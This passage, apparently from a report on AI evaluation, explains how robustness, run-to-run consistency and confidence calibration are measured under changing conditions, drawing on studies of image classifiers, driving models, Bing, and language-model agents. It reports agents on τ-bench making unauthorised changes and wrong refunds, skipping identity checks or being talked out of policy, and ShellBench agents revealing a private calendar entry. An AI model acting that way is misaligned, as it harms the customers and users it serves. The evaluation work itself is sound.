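Synthetic corruptions are convenient because an evaluator can adjust their severity. Natural shifts usually come as a single pair of datasets, one from before the shift and one from after, so an evaluator can't tell whether performance fell gradually between them. A curve like P's or Q's therefore nearly always comes from a synthetic test.

Results on synthetic tests carry over poorly to newly collected data. Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on synthetic tests with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and found a correlation of 0.24 for average performance on image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Robustness to brightness changes and to blur correlated more strongly with robustness to newly collected datasets. But training models on brightness changes or blur did little to improve their robustness to those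 datasets, despite the higher correlation.

The result varies with the natural shift. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. A combination of training methods that use synthetic image transformations achieved an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. That makes some sense, since a painting differs from a photograph in texture and style, which the transformations also alter. (This explanation is a guess; the figure is Taori and colleagues' own.)

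Performance under one natural shift doesn't reliably predict performance under another either. Corso and colleagues compared the accuracy of WILDS models under two natural shifts and one mild synthetic corruption. Accuracies under the shifts correlated less with each other than with ordinary accuracy. A company that tests its system in one new hospital therefore learns less about how it will perform in the next than it may hope. Synthetic tests are still useful for finding where performance drops sharply, but they don't reliably predict where that drop will occur in real conditions.

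### Quality and stability in trajectory prediction

Self-driving cars need to predict where nearby vehicles will go. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) builds shifts for this task from existing driving data. It ranks recorded scenes by some property, holds back an unusual portion for testing and uses the rest for training. One benchmark holds back the 15% of scenes with the most safety-relevant interactions. Another holds back scenes crowded with irrelevant road users, then removes those road users from the scenes. A third holds back scenes with unusual road layouts.

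Each model gets two scores, both made of error ratios:

ratio = reference's error / model's error.

The quality and stability scores both compare a model's errors with those of a reference, and they differ only in the reference. Quality uses a naive predictor that uses neither the map nor other vehicles, while stability uses the same model trained and tested on an ordinary random split. For each error metric, the score takes the geometric mean of the ratio on familiar scenes and the ratio on held-out scenes, √(ratio_seen · ratio_unseen), then averages over the metrics. A ratio above 1 means that the model beats the reference.

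The quality and stability rankings were nearly opposite. Wayformer ranked first of five in quality but fourth in stability. The naive predictor ranked last in quality and first in stability, with an average stability of about 1.03 across the three benchmarks, against 0.95 for Wayformer. Yet even without a shift, the best of the naive predictor's six predictions of a vehicle's final position was more than 10 metres off, compared with about 2.3 metres for Wayformer. Navarro and colleagues introduced the quality score because of this problem, which is the same one as in the 40-to-36 example.

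Relative change can be misleading. On the safety-relevant scenes, a third model, AutoBot, had the largest relative increase in its rate of predicted collisions, 45%, but that was a rise from 2.2% to 3.2%. Wayformer's rate rose by 27% and ended at 6.6%.

These scores are also poor at detecting a collapse. If a model's errors doubled on the held-out scenes of one benchmark and nothing else changed, its stability there would be 0.71, but its average over the three benchmarks would still be 0.90. Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark and attribute all the differences to the shifts, but D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds suggest that some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

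### A 47-point drop, taken apart

An accuracy figure can fall for reasons that have little to do with the model. Platte and colleagues trained classifiers to locate a walker in an old silver mine from a smartphone's magnetic field readings. The training data covered 95 classes, most of which combined a stretch of gallery with a walking direction. The researchers returned 34 months later with a newer phone, carried by someone whose recordings were not in the training data. Their main metric was precision, the share of predictions of a given location that are correct, averaged over all locations. For the best type of input, median precision fell from 65.6% to 18.7%.

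Half of the drop in precision came from counting 53 of the 95 classes as zeros in the average because they were no longer accessible. Excluding them raised precision by 23.5 points, to 42.2%. Another 21.4 points came from uncertain boundaries between segments. The markers in the mine had been removed, and the team had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks, so a prediction of the neighbouring segment that was scored as wrong might have been right. Counting neighbours as correct raised precision to 63.6%. The remaining 2.1 points came from everything else, including real change in the magnetic signatures.

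Platte and colleagues point out that the 2.1-point figure is too optimistic. Random guesses would also get about half of the gain from counting neighbours as correct. The figure also compares a lenient score after the gap with a strict one before it. Platte and colleagues put the real change between 2.1 and 23.4 points and consider only the upper figure defensible. The same models on the same recordings retained 0.29, 0.64 or 0.97 of their earlier precision, depending on the scoring rule.

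If the average leaves out the missing classes, a prediction that places the walker in an inaccessible part of the mine no longer lowers the precision of any remaining class. One type of input had a precision of 35.5% by this measure, slightly better than another's 34.0%, but 41% of its predictions placed the walker in inaccessible parts of the mine, compared with 12% for the other. Platte and colleagues therefore require that share to appear next to the precision.

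The study also provides a case that does not fit accuracy on the line. Across 96 training configurations, precision on a random split of the original recordings had no association with precision on a new phone or a new person. Among the 83 configurations that did best on the random split, the association was negative. This is partly because neighbouring test and training windows overlapped heavily, so the random split was partly a test of memory. Such leaks are common in practice, which is another reason for checking that the relationship holds before relying on it.

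### Planned degradation at Bing

Microsoft's search engine Bing degrades on purpose when it has more traffic than it can handle. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that moves Bing between six prepared states, from full to heavily reduced service. Each state fixes what every participating service does, such as how many documents a ranking model examines or how long old results stay in use. Engineers test each state on a small share of users before putting it into regular operation. This approach is close to Herlihy and Wing's lattice of specifications, and it works because the system can measure overload directly, unlike the unfamiliarity of an input.

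Bing measures quality mainly by a relevance score for its search results, and its target is to lose less than 0.5 points during an overload. In January 2026 the controller handled nine traffic surges. In the worst, traffic reached 2.38 times the normal peak and the score fell by 0.425 points. In an earlier incident without coordination, a spike of less than ten minutes lowered the score by 1.11 points. The share of repeated queries that got identical answers fell from about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

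That comparison involves two different overloads, and a faulty feature release also contributed to the earlier one. In planned tests at about twice the normal peak, relevance fell by only 0.05 and 0.02 points without the controller and not at all with it. The controller's clearer benefit in those tests was that fewer queries returned no results.

Relevance also leaves out some of what users lose. In experiments, the mildest reduced state cut the rate of very fresh results by about 11%, and mobile users reworded their searches 3.5% more often. For more than two weeks, several data centres entered reduced states every day because one model had too little capacity. The shortage looked minor because relevance and error rates stayed within their limits. Risvik and colleagues report that Bing has since tracked how often, how deeply and for how long the product is in a reduced state, and treats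 degradation as a warning in itself.

### Which metrics reveal a collapse

The formulas divide P and Q cleanly:

| Metric | P | Q | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, severities 1 to 5 | 82 | 83 | Q |
| Mean retention ratio | 0.86 | 0.87 | Q |
| Sum of errors (as in mCE) | 90 | 85 | Q |
| Sum of increases in error (as in relative mCE) | 65 | 60 | Q |
| Accuracy at the worst severity | 70 | 41 | P |
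| Absolute drop at severity 5 | 25 | 54 | P |
| Largest drop between neighbouring severities | 7 | 49 | P |

Effective robustness could favor either P or Q, depending on which severity the evaluator tested. The two have the same accuracy before the shift, so the line predicts the same accuracy for both after it, and the difference in ρ is just the difference in accuracy at the tested severity. Q leads by 13 points at severity 4 and trails by 29 at severity 5.

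Accuracy at the worst severity shows that something has gone badly wrong but not how abruptly. A system that fell to 70% at the first trace of fog and stayed there would have the same worst score as P. Only the largest drop between neighbouring levels would distinguish them, at 25 points for that system and 7 for P. That metric depends on the spacing of the levels, since a test halfway between severities 4 and 5 might split Q's fall into two smaller ones. It also misses any sharp drop beyond the last level tested. If the evaluator had stopped at severity 4, Q would have looked better than P on every row of the table. The full curve, with the range of conditions it covers, is therefore more informative than any of its summaries.

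A model can also collapse in some training runs and not in others. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times on the same data, and in 34 of the runs the network predicted a single location for everything. The mean precision was 0.325, about 31 times chance, and easily passed a significance test. The 5% quantile, the value that only the worst twentieth of runs fall below, was 0.0003, far below chance. A company deploys one trained copy, so the quantile describes its risk better than a mean over working and broken networks. Even a quantile can miss a rare failure. In another configuration, 8 of 282 runs scored around 0.70 instead of 0.94, but the 5% quantile was 0.932.

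## How well do language models and agents hold up when conditions change?

Developers rarely publish the details of the text their language models learned from. Outsiders therefore can't establish distribution shift in the strict sense, which requires comparing new inputs with the training data. Testers instead change the conditions of a task by rewording the request, renaming the fields in a tool's output, making tools fail, filling the workspace with outdated files, or giving the instructions over several turns.

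If a model's performance drops when the wording changes, the model is sensitive to that change, whatever its training data contained. Stable performance is harder to interpret. The model may handle any wording, or the new wording may have been as common in its training data as the old one.

Language models can also give different results when nothing has changed. The broadband company's agent might handle a refund request correctly on Monday and get an identical request wrong on Tuesday. If a tester rewords the request and the agent fails, the new wording may not be the cause. The tester therefore needs to know how much results vary when the request stays the same.

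### Running the same task again

Suppose an agent attempts each task k times. **pass@k** is the share of tasks on which at least one of the k runs succeeds, and **pass^k** is the share on which all k succeed. If pₜ is the agent's chance of success on task t, and there are T tasks, the expected values are

pass@k = (1/T) · Σₜ [1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ],

pass^k = (1/T) · Σₜ pₜᵏ.

For k = 1, both are just ordinary accuracy.

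Two hypothetical agents, M and N, each have 90% accuracy. Agent M has a 0.9 chance of success on every task, so its pass^3 is 0.9³, or 0.73, while its pass@3 is 0.999. Agent N always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^3 and pass@3 are both 0.90. With ten runs, M's pass^10 falls to 0.35, while N's stays at 0.90.

M is the better choice if someone can easily check each attempt. A programmer with good automatic tests can run M three times and keep a version that passes, so pass@3 is the relevant figure. An agent that issues refunds gets only one attempt, because that attempt moves the money. N suits that job better if staff can identify the tenth of requests it always gets wrong and handle those themselves. They can't do this with M, because it has no fixed set of requests that it always gets wrong.

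If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, 0.40 is a better estimate of pass^3 than 0.8³ = 0.51, because only four of the ten ways to choose three runs avoid the failed one. Cubing an observed success rate gives a figure that is too high on average.

### Rewording, renamed fields and failing tools

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured variation both with and without a change in conditions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with an agent that talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks,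 so Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 verified ones.

Each agent attempted each task five times under unchanged conditions. The measure of outcome consistency was

C_out = (1/T) · Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where p̂ₜ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent by this formula. That is intentional, since the aim was to measure consistency separately from accuracy, but it means that nobody should read the score without the accuracy next to it. Five runs are also few. An agent whose success on every task was a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, although its score with unlimited runs would be 0.

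Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve it on both benchmarks. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where they could. Some variation remains even at zero because, for example, rounding in the calculations can depend on how many other requests a server is processing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran with their default settings. Part of their variation may therefore come from random sampling.

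Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. The order doesn't matter for some tasks, but it does when a support agent must check a customer's identity before issuing a refund.

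The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- **Wording.** An older model, GPT-4o, wrote five paraphrases of each task, meant to keep its meaning.
- **Tool faults.** The test software injected errors in tool calls, authentication and connections to other software, with a probability of 0.2.
- **Interface.** Tools used different naming conventions and returned data in different formats.

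The score for each change was the retention ratio, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and interface changes. Scores varied much more between models for paraphrases, and many models lost accuracy when only the wording of the request changed. The latest models generally did somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive, since one might expect a failed connection to cause more trouble than a user writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

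The ratio has some quirks besides those of retention ratios in general. An agent that solves ten tasks in the original wording and ten different ones after the paraphrase scores 1. Capping the ratio at 1 also removes chance gains but not chance losses, so an agent that the change doesn't affect will average slightly below 1. On a benchmark of 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences in the ratio don't mean much.

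A paraphrase can also change the task by accident. If it drops the date of a flight, the agent may fail because it lacks information it needs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) rewords six benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics and tool calling, and screens the rewordings for such changes. GPT-4.1-mini writes the candidate versions, the researchers remove near-copies, and language models judge whether the rest still mean the same thing. A question stays in the study only if at least five versions pass. The judges can make mistakes too, but this screening is better than trusting the first paraphrase a model produces.

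Rabanser and colleagues also counted how often agents broke rules on τ-bench. A language model read the full record of each conversation and looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where the agent let a customer talk it out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. Newer models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The newer models' stated confidence was also closer to their actual success rate, although on GAIA it was not noticeably better at separating successes from failures.

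The overall picture is one of uneven progress. In about two years, accuracy rose substantially, rule-breaking fell, and consistency hardly moved.

### How hard was the fault test?

The near-perfect scores for faults may be due more to the test than to the agents. If each tool call fails independently with a probability of 0.2, two calls in a row will fail 4% of the time and three in a row 0.8% of the time, so an agent that keeps retrying will almost always succeed. In real outages, failures are correlated. When a payment service is down for an hour, the second and third attempts fail for the same reason as the first, and the agent has to find another route or tell someone.

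Faults of this kind also tend to be visible, because a timeout or an error message shows the agent that something is wrong. If the billing tool instead returned last month's balance in the correct format, the agent would have no reason to try again.

Something similar may explain the high scores for interface changes. A conventional program breaks if a field called "date" becomes "booking_date", but a language model can infer the field's meaning from the new name, so renaming is probably an easy test for it. A harder test would be to keep the field's name but change its meaning, say from the departure date to the date of booking.

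Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice, and they ask for benchmarks that can vary conditions more widely. They used one fault probability and one intensity of interface change, which gives one point on a degradation curve. A single point can miss a sudden drop in performance, like that of the brittle classifier Q in the earlier example, which looked excellent until the last level of fog. To find out whether an agent has a similar drop, a tester would have to raise the fault rate in steps, include long outages, and add some plausible but wrong data. The current scores show only that most of these agents can cope with occasional, obvious faults.

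### Easy questions, asked four ways

Agents might be inconsistent because their long tasks offer many chances to go wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, removes that explanation by asking short, elementary questions that require no tools. Its 544 prompts, some with text only and some with images, are grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

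Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and applied pass@4 and pass^4 to whole families of prompts. To get credit under family pass^4, a model must succeed consistently, both on repeats of the same prompt and on its variants. Family pass@4 is more lenient and measures what a model can do with repeated attempts. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt and reached 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. So for roughly one family in seven, a typical leading model could solve the problem but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Among twelve representative models, the lowest family pass^4 was 18.6%, but all twelve scored at least 98.5% on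 family pass@4, so they would look practically interchangeable on that measure alone.

The leading models' failures don't seem to be spread at random. Four runs of each of four prompts would make 16 attempts per family. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get all 16 right in only 61% of families, but the leaders did so in 85.8%. Their errors must therefore be concentrated in a minority of families, which makes them a little more like agent N than agent M. Kelly and colleagues also found that errors were concentrated by subject, with 73% of all wrong answers involving visual perception. Giving a model more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

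A company that only needs text answers may see fewer of these lapses than the headline figure, while one that reads meters from customers' photographs may see more.

The benchmark consists of easy questions that language models are known to get wrong, so models would presumably score higher on easy questions in general. The researchers wrote the first prompt of each family, the seed, in May and June 2026 and tried it on five models, four times each. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The benchmark is good for detecting a weakness and comparing models on it, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its own customers will run into that weakness.

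Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months. Some of that may come from selecting seeds that models had failed, because a model that failed a seed through bad luck in June would tend to do better in November even if it hadn't changed. Real improvement is likely too, since developers released several stronger models in those months, but results on the seeds alone can't show how much of the gain it explains. Google is also inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, which will keep the benchmark difficult and will select for failures in the same way.

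### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Every question in Humanity's Last Exam is complete, but real users often begin with part of a request and add the rest after seeing the first answer. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects performance. They took tasks with complete instructions, including programming, database queries and mathematical word problems, and split each instruction into small pieces. A language model then simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per turn.

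Across 15 models and six types of task, average performance was 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it whole. Performance stayed close to its original level when the models received all the pieces in a single message. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the pieces over several turns, and little came from splitting and rewording the instruction.

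Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times to see whether the loss was in ability or reliability. They defined a model's aptitude on a task as the 90th percentile of its scores, roughly how well it does in its better runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by roughly 15%, while unreliability more than doubled. In the terms used above, pass@k would fall a little and pass^k a lot. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then build on it even when later turns didn't fit.

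It is unclear how well a simulated user stands in for a person. A real customer might notice the wrong guess and object to it, or might be vaguer than the simulation and make the problem worse. The models tested also date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for models of late 2026. τ-bench also uses multi-turn conversations and has been run on newer models, but it has no single-turn version of each task, so it can't isolate the effect of spreading a request over several turns. The design is a more lasting contribution than the figure, because any company with a set of complete requests can split them into pieces and run the same comparison on its own agent.

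### Everyday tasks in cluttered workspaces

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the kind of errands people give a personal assistant, in workspaces that look as though someone has used them for years. Its 100 tasks were derived from more than 10 million real requests. A typical workspace holds 188 files, including emails, receipts, calendar exports and chat logs. Some of the information is out of date or contradicts other files, and a few workspaces contain phishing emails.

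The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, which left 59 combinations of model and harness and 53,100 runs. For 90 of the tasks, a language model graded the result against a list of criteria, some for correctness and some for safety. A run passed only if it met every one. The results were as follows, in percent:

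| | One run (pass@1) | Any of three (pass@3) | All three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 44.4 | 61.2 | 28.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 75.1 | 48.8 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest single-run score of the 12 models, but it passed all three attempts on slightly less than half of the tasks. It passed some attempts and failed others on 26% of tasks, compared with 33% overall (pass@3 minus pass^3).

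The total scores barely showed this. A combination's overall pass rate typically had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points across sets of attempts, because successes on some tasks made up for failures on others. The agents would therefore look stable to someone repeating the whole benchmark, even though a user who repeated a single task would often get a different result.

Some of the disagreement comes from the grader, though. Koc and colleagues had the automated judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models being evaluated. Human annotators checked a sample of its decisions on single criteria and agreed with about 90% of them, but they rejected 16 of the 80 fails. Under strict grading, one wrong fail on a single criterion is enough to fail an otherwise good run.

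The agents' difficulties also can't be attributed to clutter alone. Every ShellBench task has a messy workspace with no tidy version for comparison, so the benchmark yields no retention ratio for clutter. Individual tasks do suggest that unflagged errors in the data cause trouble. In a freight-bill reconciliation task, 214 of 531 runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. No tool returned an error message, and the agent had to work out from the records which payments were due. The fault experiment, where scores were near-perfect, did not include this kind of test.

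What ShellBench does vary is the harness, which makes it a stronger test of interface changes than renamed fields. On average the harness made little difference, with mean pass rates between 42.9% and 45.2%. For some models it mattered a good deal. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of runs in the harness Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code, a retention ratio of 0.82. The harness could even reverse a ranking: Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the harness Pi and lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Changing the harness changes the instructions, tools and software together, so the comparison doesn't reveal which of them caused the drop. A company that plans to switch harnesses should still test its own combination again instead of relying on the average. (Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. It came first, but by only 0.01 points.)

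### The right restaurant and a failing grade

In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a dinner party where every guest can get there, afford it and find something to eat. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email mentions a private event that evening. Another restaurant has two branches, and the available table is at the more distant one. The agent also has to name the files that settled the questions of budget and timing.

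Agents attempted this task 531 times and chose the right restaurant 522 times, but only 152 runs passed. Another 331 met every criterion except naming their sources, and they received the same grade as a run that sent the guests to a closed restaurant. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 91% instead of 29%.

The strict grade is defensible because the user asked for the files, and an answer that names them is easier to check. An agent that ignores part of a request may also ignore a more important part next time. But if the answer leaves out a file name, the user at most has to ask a follow-up question, while being sent to a closed restaurant ruins the evening. Nearly all the agents resolved the conflict on this task, so the 29% figure doesn't mean that agents can't cope with conflicting records.

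The effect extends beyond the dinner example, since source criteria appear in 77 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues rescored the runs without the criteria on sources and outdated information, the harness Codex moved from fourth place to first. The safety scores have a similar weakness. In the tasks chosen for public release, the most frequently failed safety criterion requires a plan for collecting a child from school, and 422 of 531 runs failed it. An answer that never mentions collecting the child also fails, so the criterion partly measures completeness.

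Grading only for correct answers can count unsafe runs as successes. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 failed a safety criterion. One task requires the agent to use a private calendar entry to pick a clinic appointment without disclosing the entry in its reply, so an agent that picks the right appointment can still do harm by revealing the entry.

Publishing the results for each criterion would help with both problems, since readers could apply their own weights. Koc and colleagues also suggest that independent reviewers judge each submission as a whole and note any checks and corrections it needed to become usable. This would be slower and more expensive than an automated judge, but it would come closer to measuring how much trouble a mistake causes the user.

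## Does a system's confidence warn of its errors?

A company can pass an agent's doubtful cases to staff only if it can tell them apart from the rest. The usual signal is a confidence score, a number attached to each answer that should equal the probability that the answer is right. The score may be too high or too low overall, or it may be just as high for wrong answers as for right ones. These faults need different measures, and one of the most widely used detects only the first.

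### Calibration and discrimination

Write cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To calculate the **expected calibration error** (ECE), an evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, such as 60% to 70%, and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The **Brier score** is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome,

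Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and lower is better for both. **AUROC**, which measures discrimination, is the AUC of the X-ray and sepsis models applied to a system's own answers: the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose system U gives 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of its answers right. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0 and U is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so U's confidence can't be used to choose which answers to check.

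System V also gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. It gives 90% confidence to 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 40% to the other 400, of which 160 are right. Its ECE is 0 as well, but its AUROC is 0.79 and its Brier score is 0.15.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give a decomposition that explains the difference in Brier scores:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

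Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both U and V. Reliability measures miscalibration and is 0 for both. Resolution measures how far each confidence group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and is 0 for U and 0.06 for V. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability each time. ECE is not proper, because a system can get a perfect ECE by reporting its average accuracy every time, as U does.

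*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration flags a model's errors and that most research on language models still leaves it out. The complaint about the research is fair, but calibration alone doesn't flag errors, as U shows.

A badly calibrated system can still separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. Suppose 30% of a system's answers are wrong, and it gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1, and staff who knew to put the threshold between 98% and 99% could catch every error.

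In **selective prediction**, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the other cases to someone else. Evaluators lower the threshold step by step and plot the error rate among the answered cases against the share of cases answered. V's error rate is 10% when it answers 60% of cases and 30% when it answers all of them. U's error rate is 30% however many cases it answers, because its confidence is no better than chance at selecting them.

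A related measure is the **confident-error rate**, the share of all outputs that are wrong and have a confidence at or above a threshold τ:

CER(τ) = (number of answers with cᵢ ≥ τ and yᵢ = 0) / N.

At a threshold of 90%, V's rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Dividing by all outputs instead of the 600 confident ones shows how many unflagged mistakes to expect in a day's work. U's rate is 0 at the same threshold, because it never reaches 90% confidence, but 30% at a threshold of 70%. Evaluators should therefore report the share of cases answered alongside the rate, because a system that answers nothing would otherwise look perfect.

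### When accuracy falls faster than confidence

Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 70% when conditions change, while its mean confidence falls only from 95% to 92%. A user relying on that confidence would expect 8 errors in 100 answers but get 30. A company monitoring mean confidence would see a drop of only 3 points, although accuracy had fallen by 25.

After the shift, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.22, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 0.22. If every answer gets the same confidence, the Brier score rises from about 0.05 to 0.26, which is worse than U's 0.21 at the same accuracy. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the confident-error rate rises from 5% to 30%, and no case goes to staff.

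A mean of 92% could also come from 99% confidence in the right answers and 76% in the wrong ones. The calibration error would be about as large, but a threshold of 90% would send every error to staff. An evaluator has to measure both calibration and discrimination after the shift to tell these situations apart.

Ovadia and colleagues ran the classic experiment on this in 2019. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured their confidence on 80 damaged versions of each test set, using 16 types of corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich at five severities. They also compared ways to improve confidence. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single number, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data from before the shift. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, in this case ten, that started training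 from different random states. The ECE on damaged CIFAR-10 images was as follows:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling had the smallest error of the three at the lower quartile, where the damage affected calibration least. At the upper quartile its error was 0.180, and the ensemble did clearly better. On a dataset of online advertisements, where the researchers replaced some of the categories with random ones, the median ECE was worse with temperature scaling than with no correction (0.113 against 0.097). Temperature scaling is fitted to familiar data, so it can't be expected to work on unfamiliar data.

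Every method's confidence scores got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on the ordinary test set usually didn't carry over to shifted data. Ensembles did best on most of the tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In one test, classifiers had to identify bacteria from DNA, and the data included kinds of bacteria absent from training. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

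### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The classifiers in those experiments produce a probability for every label. A language model answers in text, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as its confidence.

One option is to use **token probabilities**. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the model's probability for that exact wording. But the model may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "billing" and "the billing team". Some companies also don't reveal these probabilities to customers.

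An evaluator can also ask the model to give its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the **stated confidence** is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities.

The third source is **agreement between samples**. The evaluator asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers match. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked definite, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing. This method requires extra runs, and it can miss errors that a model repeats every time. Agent N, which always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, could show perfect agreement even on those tasks.

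Confidence estimates based on agreement were more reliable than token probabilities in one recent test on shifted inputs. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits a confidence estimate on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tests it on another group. The agreement-based method had an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for token probabilities. However, a variant that also used token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw token probabilities on a different kind of mathematics. As with temperature scaling, the relationship the method had learned no longer held on the new data.

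### What the 2026 tests found

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored them by Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Despite reasonable accuracy, several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true odds. For example, with four options, a random guesser that always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 99% gets a worse score of 0.29.

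Models generally scored higher when they were larger or used more reasoning effort, but newer models were not always better. Two models beat the human tester. The test had only 200 questions, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If a change of conditions makes cases harder, confidence should therefore fall less than accuracy, as in the example above. This is an inference, because the study varied difficulty rather than deployment conditions. It is consistent with *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), which found that overconfidence was the main failure in small open models tested on shifted data.

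Training can partly improve calibration when conditions change. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics problems to report confidence before and after reasoning, then tests them on other subjects. On two sets of general questions, its ECE was lower than the best competing method's for both model sizes, but calibration on unfamiliar subjects remained difficult. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower ECE than most competing methods on damaged images, and good calibration for a language model trained on one set of questions and tested on others.

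Such training can also reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, a calibration method called Iterate lowered average accuracy on five standard benchmarks by 21.3 points when the calibration data differed from the test data, but raised it slightly when the two matched. A company that adjusts a model's confidence should therefore test the model's accuracy again.

In Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues' study of agents, the newer models' confidence was better calibrated on GAIA, but it was not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

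### Questions that have no answer

Confidence is only useful if it changes what the system does. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets include more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training, while others leave out a necessary fact. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Abstaining here can mean asking for the weight or explaining why it matters, as well as answering "I don't know".

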